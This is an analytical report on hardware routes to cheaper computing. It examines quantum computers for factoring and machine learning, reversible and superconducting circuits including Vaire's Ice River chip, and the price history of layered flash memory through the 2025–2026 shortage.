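Estimates of the number of qubits needed for factoring have fallen much faster than the price of machine time. In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney cut this to under a million qubits in 2025. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) gives 100,000, using a more compact error-correcting code. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) lowers the estimate further, though operations on atomic qubits are slow. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, assume that each measurement takes a millisecond. They show that dividing the work among linked modules would add only 16% to the running time, so nobody would have to build one enormous machine.

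*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives the most complete recent figures. It estimates that the algorithm would run in 3.14 days on about 23,000 qubits, or in an hour and a quarter on 611,000. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error, and the estimate assumes that this type never happens.

Part of the fall since 2019 in the number of qubits needed comes from accepting a longer run. That number fell about 870-fold, but qubits multiplied by hours, which is closer to a cost, fell only 90-fold for the slower design and 210-fold for the faster one. Both are still much larger improvements than the roughly 16-fold that AI chips would make in seven years at their current rate.

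Rigetti's machine has 108 qubits, according to AWS's *Amazon Braket adds support for Rigetti's 108-qubit Cepheus QPU* (2026), so renting one qubit for an hour costs about $38. If a machine with 23,000 cat qubits rented at the same price per qubit, factoring one key would cost $66 million. At the price of Choi and colleagues' Amazon server, 10^16 processor-years would cost about $1.5 × 10^19. Factoring would become more than 200 billion times cheaper, equal to nearly a century of progress at computing's long-run rate. Both prices are very rough, but even after a thousandfold correction the fall would be huge. But it would affect only this problem and a few others with the same structure, and nobody is paying the old price.

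### Quantum machine learning

Quantum mechanics uses very large matrices, so quantum computers seem well suited to neural networks, which mostly multiply matrices. According to the computer scientist Ewin Tang, a series of quantum algorithms proposed in the 2010s appeared to perform tasks such as linear regression exponentially faster than classical algorithms. Tang and others then found classical algorithms that removed the exponential advantage of several of them.

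For most of the remaining proposals, the difficulty is getting data into the machine. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their hypothetical quantum computer could read at most one gigabit a second, compared with 10,000 for an ordinary chip. It would need 19 minutes to read a language model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, which a B200 can read in less than a fiftieth of a second. Reading the training text is less of a problem, since ten trillion tokens at 16 bits each would take about two days. But measurement destroys the quantum state, so an algorithm that needs many runs may have to load its data again each time.

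Researchers have proposed quantum memories that hold a whole dataset and can look up many entries at once in superposition. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) that maintaining such a memory takes so many ordinary processors that those processors could often solve the problem on their own.

Zhao and colleagues' method avoids storing the data. The machine takes one random sample at a time, uses it to rotate its quantum state very slightly, and then discards it. After enough samples, the rotations add up to a usable summary of the dataset. Zhao and colleagues proved that a small quantum computer can sort items into two classes this way, while any classical machine that matches it on the same number of samples needs exponentially more memory. The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about classical algorithms.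 In simulations with film reviews and genetic data, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced between ten thousand and a million times as many stored numbers.

However, the saving is in memory, which is cheap at this scale. A million times 60 numbers, at 32 bits each, take up about a quarter of a gigabyte, which an ordinary phone can hold. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory may well be faster, because the quantum machine still has to process every sample.

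The advantage would matter only for datasets too large for classical memory, and these take a long time to load. A dataset of 10^14 numbers fills 400 terabytes. If each number took only one 10-microsecond gate, loading the dataset once would take 32 years. Zhao and colleagues hope that machines could do much of this work in parallel, but the team has not yet worked out how long a complete run would take.

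The evidence for a quantum advantage is stronger when the data come from quantum systems. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) compares a fully quantum method with methods that measure the quantum data before analysing them. With more than 30 to 40 qubits, the quantum method kept its advantage despite substantial noise, though only on one specially chosen learning problem. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) also finds the largest advantages on quantum data. It notes that a quantum computer can run any classical learning algorithm, but that tasks without a quantum advantage are better run on whichever hardware is cheaper, usually classical. Text, images and computer code do not come from quantum experiments, so these results have little relevance to most of AI.

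### What cheaper training would require

A quantum computer that trained neural networks in the usual way would be far too slow. Running a model with 70 billion parameters on a single token requires about 70 billion multiplications, which would take Hoefler and colleagues' machine 77 days. Even a quartic speedup, which nobody has found for training, would not be enough if the algorithm still had to run the whole network each time, because the two-week deadline allows 2.8 million operations per run and one token needs 25,000 times as many.

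To make training cheaper, researchers would therefore have to find an algorithm that reaches good parameters without running the network step by step. The speedup would have to be much larger than quadratic and, because of Amdahl's law, apply to nearly all of the work.

The algorithm would also have to produce a small answer. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model contain 1.1 trillion bits, and each run of a machine with 10,000 logical qubits yields at most 10,000 bits. Reading out all of them would take more than 100 million runs, or three and a half years at one second per run. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by extracting a very compact classical model, but their method works for simple classifiers and similar tasks. Nobody has shown that a capable language model could be made that compact.

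Finally, the advantage over classical methods would have to last, which it did not for several proposals from the 2010s. AI companies could run a classical method that came close to the quantum one on hardware they already own.

If someone did find such an algorithm, the timing of the price fall would depend on the hardware available. If large error-corrected machines did not yet exist, the discovery would give companies a reason to build them, and the price would fall gradually as they did. If chemists and codebreakers had already paid for such machines, the price of training could fall within months, because only the software would be missing. Software for quantum computers can also improve quickly. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase* reports that researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum company QuEra had language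 models redesign quantum circuits for eight tasks. The models cut the combined demand for qubits and running time by a factor of between four and 9,100, mostly by finding new ways to organise the calculation.

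## Reversible circuits

A reversible circuit does the same digital arithmetic as an ordinary chip but recovers most of the energy that switches its transistors. In theory, the heat from each operation can fall almost to nothing. But the circuit saves energy only if it switches slowly, so doing the same work in the same time takes more chips. AI chips currently cost so much more than the electricity they use that buying more of them to save electricity would make computing more expensive.

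### Why switching makes heat

A chip represents a 1 by charging a wire to a voltage V, and a 0 by emptying it. The wire and the transistors attached to it have a capacitance C, the amount of charge they hold per volt. To write a 1, a transistor connects the wire to a power supply that stays at V throughout. The supply delivers a charge of CV, and so an energy of CV². Half of this energy ends up on the wire. The other half heats the transistor, because the charge drops from V to the wire's lower voltage as it flows through. To write a 0, a second transistor connects the wire to ground, and the energy on the wire also turns into heat. Each switch between 0 and 1 therefore produces ½CV² of heat, and a full cycle produces CV².

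Lower resistance doesn't help, because it only lets a larger current flow for a shorter time. In an ordinary circuit, engineers can cut the loss only by reducing C or V. A wire with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad (10^-15 farads), charged to 0.7 volts, loses about 0.25 femtojoules per switch. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) cites an industry roadmap on which the typical loss levels off at about 0.2 femtojoules around 2030. Michael Frank has worked on reversible circuits since the 1990s, first at MIT, then at Sandia National Laboratories, and now at Vaire Computing, the start-up that has built the most advanced reversible chip.

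Most of the capacitance is in the wires. In the interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (Muehlhauser 2014), DeBenedictis, then also at Sandia, said that wires accounted for 75% to 90% of the energy used by logic. Recovering the charge on the wires therefore also reduces the energy needed to move data, though only within the chip.

### Computing without erasing

In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing a bit must release some heat. A bit of unknown value can be in either of two states, but resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, this requires releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, as TechRadar's *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* notes. The 0.2 femtojoules on the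 roadmap is about 70,000 times this minimum.

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so a circuit that keeps only the output loses information. Landauer realised that a computer that never erased anything could in principle run without using any energy. As Fanatical Futurist (2025) recounts, he also saw that such a computer would have to keep all its intermediate results, and that erasing them later would use the energy it had saved.

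Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. His computer runs a program forwards and records enough at each step to undo it. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing, and runs the program backwards until only the input and the answer remain. This takes about twice as many steps and requires enough memory to hold the whole record.

Bennett later found a way to use less memory by undoing parts of the program as it runs. A program divided into 1,024 equal stretches then needs 11 stored checkpoints instead of 1,024, but the computer has to run 59,049 stretches, 58 times as many as the original program. Reversible chips avoid such large overheads by undoing each small block of logic soon after using it, which takes extra transistors and wires.

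### Charging slowly

Avoiding erasure does not by itself save the ½CV² lost at each switch. Engineers can recover most of that energy with a technique called adiabatic switching. The supply starts at the voltage of the wire and rises gradually to V over a time T, so the charge never drops far. The current is CV/T, and a current I through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R. Over the whole ramp, the loss is

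(CV/T)² × R × T = CV² × RC/T

RC is roughly the time an ordinary circuit takes to charge the wire. A ramp lasting 20 times RC loses a tenth of ½CV², and one lasting 200 times RC loses a hundredth. To write a 0, the circuit ramps the supply voltage back down, which returns the charge to the supply. A resonator, in which energy swings back and forth, stores the recovered energy until the next ramp.

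The supply has to match the wire's voltage before the two connect, or charge will rush across and waste energy as heat. The right voltage depends on whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1, so the circuit must still hold that information elsewhere. A circuit that recovers nearly all its energy therefore has to be logically reversible.

Leakage limits how slow the ramp can usefully be. A transistor that is switched off still conducts a little, and the longer the ramp, the more charge escapes. If R_off is the resistance of a transistor that is off, the total loss is about

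C²V²R/T + V²T/R_off

A reversible circuit loses the least energy when its voltage ramp lasts T = C√(R × R_off), where C is the capacitance being charged, R is the resistance it charges through, and R_off is the resistance it leaks through. Leakage then causes half the loss. If R_off is a million times R, the best ramp lasts 1,000 times RC, and the circuit loses 1/250 as much energy as an ordinary one.

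In a Hacker News discussion that includes a comment by colanderman, one participant argues that adiabatic circuits typically cut power only tenfold. Another replies that fully reversible circuits can do far better, with a maximum saving of roughly the square root of the ratio of a transistor's conductance when on to its conductance when off. The formula supports the second view, at least for an ideal circuit with a perfect resonator.

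### What slowness costs

A circuit that takes twice as long over each operation does half as much work in its lifetime, so the hardware cost of each operation doubles. Its energy cost halves. The total cost per operation is

aT + b/T

where aT is the cost of hardware and b/T the cost of energy. The total is lowest when T = √(b/a).

Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley starts from the same trade-off between speed and power. FirstPrinciples explains that a reversible chip uses a quarter of the power at half the clock speed, so two half-speed chips do the work of one full-speed chip on half the electricity. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that this makes AI the most promising use, because AI computations already run in parallel on many chips. If the chips ran slowly enough to need little cooling, operators could also pack them closer together.

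At current prices, the second chip costs far more than the electricity it saves. On the earlier estimate for a one-gigawatt Blackwell site, each GPU accounts for about $18,900 of the site's yearly costs, including $1,300 for electricity. Suppose Nvidia sold a reversible version at the same price that used as much energy at full speed as the ordinary GPU. Running two at half speed would save $650 a year in electricity but add $17,600 in other costs, so the price of computing would almost double.

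Even if the operator had to double only the GPUs, and the building and its power and cooling equipment shrank in proportion to the electricity used, the yearly cost would still rise by about a quarter. If the reversible chip used less energy even at full speed, the operator would have even less reason to slow it down, because doing so would save less electricity.

The trade has worsened since 2014, when DeBenedictis estimated that buying a computer cost about as much as powering it over its lifetime. The table shows how much an operator could gain at different ratios of energy cost to all other costs, if a reversible chip has the same price as an ordinary one and uses the same energy at full speed.

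| Energy cost ÷ other costs, at full speed | Best slowdown | Fall in the price of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (Blackwell site) | None | None |
| 1 (DeBenedictis, 2014) | None | None |
| 10 | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 100 | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| 1,000 | 32-fold | 16-fold |

Electricity would have to cost about $1.10 per kilowatt-hour, 13 times what Epoch AI assumes, before slowing the chips down saved money. For a 16-fold fall in the price of computing, energy would have to cost a thousand times as much as everything else. Removing Nvidia's profit margin would close only a little of the gap, because even if Nvidia sold its GPUs at production cost, electricity would be only about a tenth of the total cost.

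The economist Robin Hanson has applied this trade-off to a future in which hardware is very cheap. At the speed that minimizes cost, aT equals b/T, so owners spend as much on hardware as on energy. The total cost is then 2√(ab), so if the price of hardware fell to a quarter while energy prices stayed the same, the price of computing would only halve. If the price of hardware halved every two and a half years, the price of computing would halve every five years.

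Reversible chips are thus unlikely to cause a sudden fall in the price of computing by themselves. When slowing them down first saves money, the saving is almost zero, and it grows only gradually as hardware becomes cheaper. Even at a ratio of 4, it is only 20%.

### Vaire's chips

Several groups built reversible chips in the 1990s. According to Fanatical Futurist, the logic of MIT's chips worked, but the external power supply wasted the energy they recovered. Vaire, founded in London in 2021, put the power supply, a resonator, on the chip. Frank says that Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, is the first to combine reversible logic with such a supply, and that neither saves a meaningful amount of energy without the other.

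The company tested Ice River in August 2025. The chip used about 30% less energy than an ordinary one doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in EE Times, gives figures for two tasks. A conventional circuit used 1.77 times as much energy as the chip to charge and discharge a bank of capacitors, and 1.41 times as much to run an adder, so the chip saved 29% on the adder. It ran at 500 megahertz, about a quarter of the speed of a current AI chip.

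Vaire had hoped for somewhat more. Before the chip arrived, Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that simulations showed an energy saving of half. Kahn (2025) reported in May that the company claimed it could halve the electricity needed for many computations, including AI, though nobody had verified this independently.

The comparison with a conventional circuit may also overstate Ice River's savings. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Vaire measured them against a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly. If that driver powered the same reversible circuit, a well-designed ordinary adder could use less energy than the baseline, because it needs fewer transistors. Earley told Clarke that her team had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that the second chip would aim for competitive speed, power and area.

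Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. In the long term, it wants to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times more energy-efficient than ordinary chips, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. Fanatical Futurist puts that processor 10 or 15 years away. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* described the company's early silicon as proof of concept and the company as a small team with seed funding. In September, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) reported that more demonstrators still had to follow. In November, Vaire's website listed no results from a second chip.

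### Superconducting circuits

Some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero, and circuits made from them can switch using very little energy. Their basic switch is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. *Beyond Moore's technologies* (Soloviev, Klenov and colleagues, 2017) gives about 2 × 10^-19 joules per switch for the standard designs, a thousand times less than the 2 × 10^-16 joules for ordinary logic. Practical clock speeds are below 100 gigahertz.

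These circuits usually run at 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature. If a real one needs 500, each switch uses 10^-16 joules including cooling, half as much as in ordinary logic. Landauer's limit is 70 times lower at 4.2 kelvin than at room temperature, but the work of an ideal refrigerator exactly cancels the gain.

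Adiabatic superconducting circuits lose much less energy than standard ones because they change state gradually. In 2014, DeBenedictis mentioned a researcher in New York with a superconducting circuit that used less than kT per operation, though it did not yet perform logic. The drawback, as with adiabatic transistors, is that the energy saving depends on changing state slowly.

Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026), in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, propose a way to make reversible circuits faster. Their device stores two bits in two coupled superconducting loops. Its state behaves like a ball in a landscape with four valleys, one for each combination of bits. The usual method keeps the ball near the bottom of a valley and changes the landscape slowly, because a fast change could throw the ball into the wrong valley.

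The new method uses the ball's motion instead. The controls remove the ridge between two valleys, so that a ball in either one rolls into the other. Halfway across, the ball is in the same place whichever valley it came from, but the direction of its momentum still shows where it started. The controls then raise the ridge again at exactly the right moment. In the other pair of valleys, the ball ends in the same valley wherever it started, which erases information, so the device is only partly reversible. Together, these moves perform a NAND operation, from which engineers can build any other logic.

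Tang and colleagues tested both methods in simulation. The fast version of the new method used about 30 kT per operation and was six times faster than the usual method at the same energy. A slower version used 16 kT and was seven times faster than its counterpart. When the usual method ran as fast as the fast version, it used 3.6 times as much energy and gave the wrong result 13% of the time.

At 4.2 kelvin, 30 kT is less than 2 × 10^-21 joules. Even if refrigeration takes 500 joules for each joule of heat removed, the operation would use over 200 times less energy than one ordinary logic switch. But nobody has built the gate, and the simulated figure excludes the energy used by the equipment that would control it. In simulation, the fast version also made two errors in ten million operations. At that rate, a million gates each performing a billion operations a second would make 200 million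 errors a second.

Size is probably the greater obstacle. Soloviev and colleagues put the practical density in 2017 at 2.5 million junctions per square centimetre, while a current AI chip has roughly ten billion transistors in the same area. A clock fifty times faster would offset only a small part of this difference. Tolpygo (2016), in *Superconductor Digital Electronics*, found that the number of junctions in the largest circuits had doubled only every 4.5 years. Even if it doubled every year and ordinary chips stopped improving, superconducting circuits would take more than 16 years to catch up. Earlier studies predicted circuits of a million junctions by 2005 and a superconducting supercomputer by 2011, but both predictions failed.

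Ordinary chips are also catching up in energy efficiency. Soloviev and colleagues cited a study's projection that a superconducting computer would perform 250 billion operations a second per watt, about 40 times as many as the leading supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. Frank and Edwards report that the American supercomputer Frontier had reached 52 billion by 2022, which reduces the projected advantage to about fivefold.

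A superconducting memory bit announced in October 2026 has similar weaknesses. Physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimate that switching it takes only about five times the energy of Landauer's limit. TechRadar points out that this estimate relies on simulations and leaves out refrigeration, and that one of the paper's three reviewers opposed publication, arguing that the team had not measured the thermodynamic work.

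### How far the savings could go

Frank's case for reversible circuits rests mainly on heat. Chipmakers can still fit more transistors into a package, especially by stacking them, but the heat has to leave through much the same surface, so ordinary chips must run more slowly or leave some transistors idle. Frank and Edwards modelled transistors for six dates between 2022 and 2037, and calculated how much switching ordinary and adiabatic circuits could do for a given amount of heat per square centimetre. Adiabatic circuits did up to 21 times as much as ordinary ones at standard voltages, and up to about 100 times as much when each design used its best voltage. When both used the voltage that suited the adiabatic circuit, it did about 400 times as much.

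These results are preliminary, and the model leaves out one type of leakage and the extra circuitry that reversible designs need. The 21-fold advantage applies at 0.18 watts per square centimetre, when both kinds of chip run very slowly. In the model, ordinary switching rises in proportion to the heat allowed, but adiabatic switching rises only with the square root of that heat. If both trends continue, the advantage disappears at about 80 watts per square centimetre. Nvidia's H100 can give off slightly more than that, with up to 700 watts from a chip of about eight square centimetres.

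A reversible chip running at 0.18 watts per square centimetre would do about a twentieth of the work of an ordinary chip running at the H100's heat level. An operator would need about twenty times as many chips to use a twentieth of the energy per operation, which makes sense only if chips are very cheap. The case for reversible circuits is stronger in stacked chips. If a hundred layers share the heat that one layer gave off, ordinary circuits do no more work in total, but adiabatic ones do ten times as much, with each layer doing a tenth of the work that one layer did alone. The price of computing would then fall only if the stack cost less than ten times as much as a single layer.

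DeBenedictis has been more cautious about timing. In 2014 he expected someone to demonstrate reversible logic below kT within a few years, but he did not expect wide use by 2030, except perhaps where power is very expensive, as in spacecraft and medical implants. He argued mainly that a demonstration would show whether computing faces a hard energy limit, and would cost very little compared with the $7 trillion a year that he attributed to semiconductors and the industries that depend on them. In *The opportunities and controversies of reversible computing* (2017), DeBenedictis, Mee and Frank acknowledge "myriad technical and political issues". DeBenedictis, who now runs the company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead.

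The resonator is one of the main difficulties. Each cycle, it loses a fraction 2π/Q of its stored energy, where Q is a measure of its quality. An ordinary circuit loses all the energy stored on its wires and as much again in charging them, so a resonator can cut the loss by a factor of at most about Q/π. Frank's group at Sandia simulated a resonator with a Q of about 3,000, which would allow a 950-fold saving, but they used a simple model of the circuit it would drive. Vaire's goal of a 4,000-fold saving would require a Q of more than 12,000. Coils on ordinary chips typically have a Q of around ten, which limits the saving to about threefold. This may partly explain why Ice River saves so little.

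Vaire also wants to raise the clock speed to one gigahertz. Coils usually have a higher Q at higher frequencies, but halving the ramp time doubles the loss in the transistors, so the faster chip would not necessarily save more energy.

Reversible logic also takes up more space, because it has to keep information that an ordinary circuit would discard and needs extra gates to undo each step. In simulations by Sandia National Laboratories, a simple circuit on an old 350-nanometre process used up to 5,000 times less energy per device than conventional logic. After allowing for the extra circuitry, the laboratory claims a saving of more than 99%, which could mean as little as a 100-fold reduction. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that using more of these chips would make up for their slowness but raise the cost.

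The software that chip designers use to arrange billions of standard gates automatically doesn't support reversible ones, so Vaire's engineers had to do much of Ice River's design by hand. DeBenedictis expected new tools to be expensive and engineers to need retraining. Programmers would have less to learn, because Vaire intends to hide the reversible logic behind a conventional interface so that existing software can run unchanged.

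### From energy to price

Electricity for the GPUs makes up only about 3% of the cost of a Blackwell site. If reversible circuits eliminated all of it without slowing anything down, the saving would equal about a month of progress in AI chips at the current rate. If everything in the GPU achieved the saving measured on Ice River's adder, computing would become less than 1% cheaper.

In other respects, reversible circuits have advantages over optical processors and quantum computers. They use exact digital arithmetic, so they could train models as well as run them, and in principle they could do nearly all the work of an AI chip. Vaire also made Ice River on a standard 22-nanometre CMOS process. If the circuits worked well, manufacturers could make them in existing factories, although those factories would probably have to add better resonators.

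Reversible circuits could matter much more if something else made hardware cheap. If every cost except electricity fell a thousandfold, computing with ordinary circuits would become only 14 times cheaper, because electricity would then be almost the entire cost. With ideal reversible circuits running nine times more slowly, it would become about 62 times cheaper. If that happened all at once, it would pass the 54-fold mark for a ten-year break.

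## Flash memory built in layers

Flash memory keeps data in phones, memory cards and solid-state drives (SSDs) when the power is off. Since about 2013, manufacturers have built its cells in layers on a single piece of silicon, at first a few dozen and now more than three hundred. Flash stores data and does no arithmetic, but it has been sold in this form long enough to show how layering can affect price. The price per gigabyte kept falling after the change, though more slowly than before.

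### Why flat cells stopped shrinking

A flash cell is a transistor with a small store of electrons next to it. The stored electrons change the voltage needed to turn the transistor on, so the chip can read the cell by testing that voltage. A cell with two distinguishable levels of charge holds one bit, and a cell with eight levels holds three.

For years manufacturers made flash cheaper by shrinking the cells. Scotten Jones, who runs IC Knowledge, a firm that models chip manufacturing costs, describes in *3D NAND* (2016) how Samsung went from a 120-nanometre process in 2003 to a 16-nanometre one in 2014. Density rose from 0.006 to 1.1 gigabits per square millimetre over that period. By the end, each cell held only a few electrons, and neighbouring cells disturbed each other.

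Patterning, or printing a circuit's outline on the wafer and etching it, had also become very expensive. The finest lines were too narrow to print in one pass, so manufacturers had to form them in several rounds of deposition and etching. Jones estimates that patterning and these extra steps made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of processing a 16-nanometre wafer.

### Making all the layers at once

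In a layered chip, the cells sit above one another along vertical holes. Samsung's process has five main steps:

1. Machines cover the wafer with alternating films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, one pair for each layer of cells.
2. A single mask marks the positions of the holes, and an etching machine cuts each hole through all the films.
3. Other machines line the holes with a material that traps electrons and a thin tube of silicon that carries current.
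4. At the edge of the memory area, further etching cuts the films into a staircase, so that a vertical wire can reach each layer.
5. Etching opens long slots through the stack and removes the nitride, and tungsten fills the gaps.

A cell forms wherever a hole passes through a sheet of tungsten, so one printed pattern creates cells in every layer and its cost is spread across them. Jones estimates that patterning makes up less than a third of the cost of Samsung's 32-layer wafers. In 2020 he forecast on SemiWiki that the number of masks would rise 1.7-fold between 2017 and 2025 while the number of layers rose 8.5-fold.

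Etching the deep holes is the hardest part. Jones wrote on SemiWiki in 2017 that some of the etches take 30 to 60 minutes per wafer. When a hole would be too deep, manufacturers finish one stack and build another on top, which requires more masks. Jones calculated that at 96 layers, using two stacks instead of one adds about 14% to the cost.

As a simple model of these costs, suppose a 32-layer wafer costs 100 units to process: 65 for control circuits, wiring and shared patterning, 30 for depositing films and 5 for deep etching. The film cost rises in proportion to the number of layers, and the etching cost rises with the square of the depth, because each layer takes longer to cut than the one above. Each additional stack costs 50 units, which roughly reproduces Jones's 14%.

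| Layers | Shared costs | Films | Deep etching | Extra stacks | Whole wafer | Cost per bit (32 layers = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 65 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 128 | 65 | 120 | 80 | 0 | 265 | 66 |
| 300, one stack | 65 | 281 | 439 | 0 | 786 | 84 |
| 300, three stacks | 65 | 281 | 146 | 100 | 593 | 63 |

The first 96 extra layers cut the cost per bit by a third, and the next 172 save almost nothing. The division of costs is invented, but the model's saving of 27% from 32 to 64 layers is close to the 30% that the manufacturer Micron expected. Actual costs fell further than in the table because manufacturers also packed the holes more tightly and stored more bits in each cell. Even so, Jones (2020) warned in *Economics in the 3D Era* that the cost per bit might stop falling beyond 400 layers.

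Layer counts have also grown more slowly than he forecast. He expected an average of 512 layers in 2025, but the latest SK hynix flash in *News Posts matching #NAND*, a collection of hardware news, has 321.

The first layered chips also brought only a modest gain in density. Samsung's 32-layer chips held 1.7 times as many bits per square millimetre as its last flat design, so each vertical cell took up roughly 19 times as much area as a flat one. The larger cells were easier to print and held more electrons, but their size offset most of the gain from stacking. With 64 layers, density reached 3.6 times that of flat flash. By 2022, a 232-layer chip from the Chinese manufacturer YMTC had raised this to about 14 times, based on figures from TechInsights.

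### The price record

IBM's storage researchers have compiled a price series that covers the whole change. *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends* (Lauhoff and Decad, 2024) divides the industry's yearly flash revenue by the capacity it shipped (NAND is the type of flash used for bulk storage). This gives an average price across everything from memory cards to data-centre drives, so it can change when the mix of products does. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025) gives the figure for 2024, and Lauhoff and Shahidi's 2026 update gives the one for 2025.

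From 2008 to 2013, before layered flash could have had any effect, the price fell by 29% a year. The table compares later prices with what they would have been if they had kept falling at that rate.

| Year | Cents per gigabyte | Cents at the 2008–2013 rate | Years behind that trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 333 | | |
| 2013 | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| 2015 | 40 | 31 | 0.7 |
| 2016 | 32 | 22 | 1.1 |
| 2017 | 32 | 16 | 2.1 |
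| 2018 | 25 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 2019 | 14 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| 2022 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | about 7 | 1.1 | 5.5 |

The price never dropped below the earlier trend. A longer baseline would make the later record look worse, because the price probably fell even faster in earlier years. The analyst Jim Handy told Enterprise Storage Forum, in *All-Flash Array Economics*, that a gigabyte cost $8.00 in 2007 and 71 cents in 2012, a fall of 38% a year.

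### The shortage of 2016 to 2018

The switch to layers at first helped keep prices up. Jones estimates that converting a flat-flash factory to layers cost three to five times as much as upgrading it to the next flat process. The flash manufacturer Kioxia says in *The Layers Race* (2020) that layered flash requires five to six times as much capital, but Jones argues that such comparisons confuse converting a factory with building one. In his model, a new factory for layered flash costs slightly less than a new one for flat flash. Conversion also took production lines out of use, and a trade article reposted in the forum thread *NAND scaling in the future* warned that shortages could follow from the second half of 2016.

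Webb (2017), a consultant speaking at an industry conference, said that market reports showed flash prices rising by 50% to 100%, while manufacturers reported rises of 15% to 30%. Production costs were falling at the same time. The IBM average stayed at 32 cents in 2017, probably because it also includes products whose prices rose less.

Manufacturers needed different numbers of layers to make layered flash more cheaply than flat flash. Micron's first layered chips, with 32 layers, already cost less per bit to make than its flat ones. Jones believes that Samsung reached that point at 48 layers, and Toshiba said that it would do so at 64. By 2017, layered chips accounted for most of the flash bits produced, but customers were still paying high prices because of a shortage.

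Handy (2015) had predicted this sequence, with prices staying stable into 2017 and a historic collapse coming only once layered flash could compete with flat flash. By 2019 there was a glut, and Handy (2019) reported that prices had plunged to the production cost of 64-layer chips, below 8 cents a gigabyte. IBM's average, which includes finished drives, fell 46% that year.

### The prices of 2025 and 2026

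A much larger shortage began in late 2025. Flash manufacturers had cut production earlier in the year, and then a shortage of hard disks led cloud companies to seek SSDs. In September 2025 the research firm TrendForce expected prices to rise 5% to 10% in the next quarter (Evertiq, *NAND flash prices to rise 5–10% in 4Q25*, 2025), but they rose 33% to 38% (Evertiq, *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026*, 2026). Prices rose another 55% to 60% in the first quarter of 2026 and 70% to 75% in the second, according to StoreHub (2026), an American university project on storage research. The price of SSDs for data centres rose from 8 to 15 cents a gigabyte to around 50 cents.

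The average price per bit rose another 16% in the third quarter, and industry revenue was about five times that of a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*. Samsung's sales were $28 billion, or 27.9% of the market, according to *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2% Kioxia重回第三名* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Total sales for the quarter were therefore about $100 billion. The industry shipped roughly 1,000 exabytes (billions of gigabytes) in 2025. If it shipped between 250 and 330 exabytes in that quarter, the average price was 30 to 40 cents a gigabyte, about the same as between 2015 and 2017.

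So demand from AI data centres seems to have undone about ten years of falling prices in roughly one year. Flash for phones and PCs has since become cheaper. CNews' *Кристаллы NAND для смартфонов и ПК подешевели на 32% за квартал* (2026) reports that the price of 512-gigabit chips fell 32% in a quarter to $14.30, or about 22 cents a gigabyte. But prices for data-centre drives were still rising, and most new factory capacity will not arrive until 2029 or later.

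### A jump or a continued trend?

The price record contains no ten-year discontinuity. The fall in 2019 packed 1.8 years of progress at the 2008–2013 rate into one year, a discontinuity of 0.8 years. Measured against the slower 2013–2018 rate, the discontinuity was 2.5 years, but much of the fall only made up for the shortage. The 47% fall in 2023 was about as large, and part of it reversed the next year.

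Adding layers kept the price of flash memory falling. The price fell by 22% a year from 2013 to 2023, and SemiAnalysis puts the fall in cost per bit at 21% a year since layered flash went on sale. Prices rebounded after 2023, so the average fall from 2013 to 2025 was 17% a year.

Growth in flash density slowed before layered flash arrived. In Jones's data, the density of flat flash grew 1.78-fold a year from 2000 to 2010, then 1.43-fold a year until about 2015. Layered flash continued at 1.43-fold. In September 2013, Decad, Fontana and Hetzler warned in *The Impact of Areal Density and Millions of Square Inches* that the historical fall in storage costs would not last. They were right that it would slow, but it would probably have slowed much more with flat flash alone. The average price fell eightfold over the eight years from 2015 to 2023. Layers probably account for most of that fall,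 because flat cells had almost no room left to shrink.

### Why stacking worked for flash

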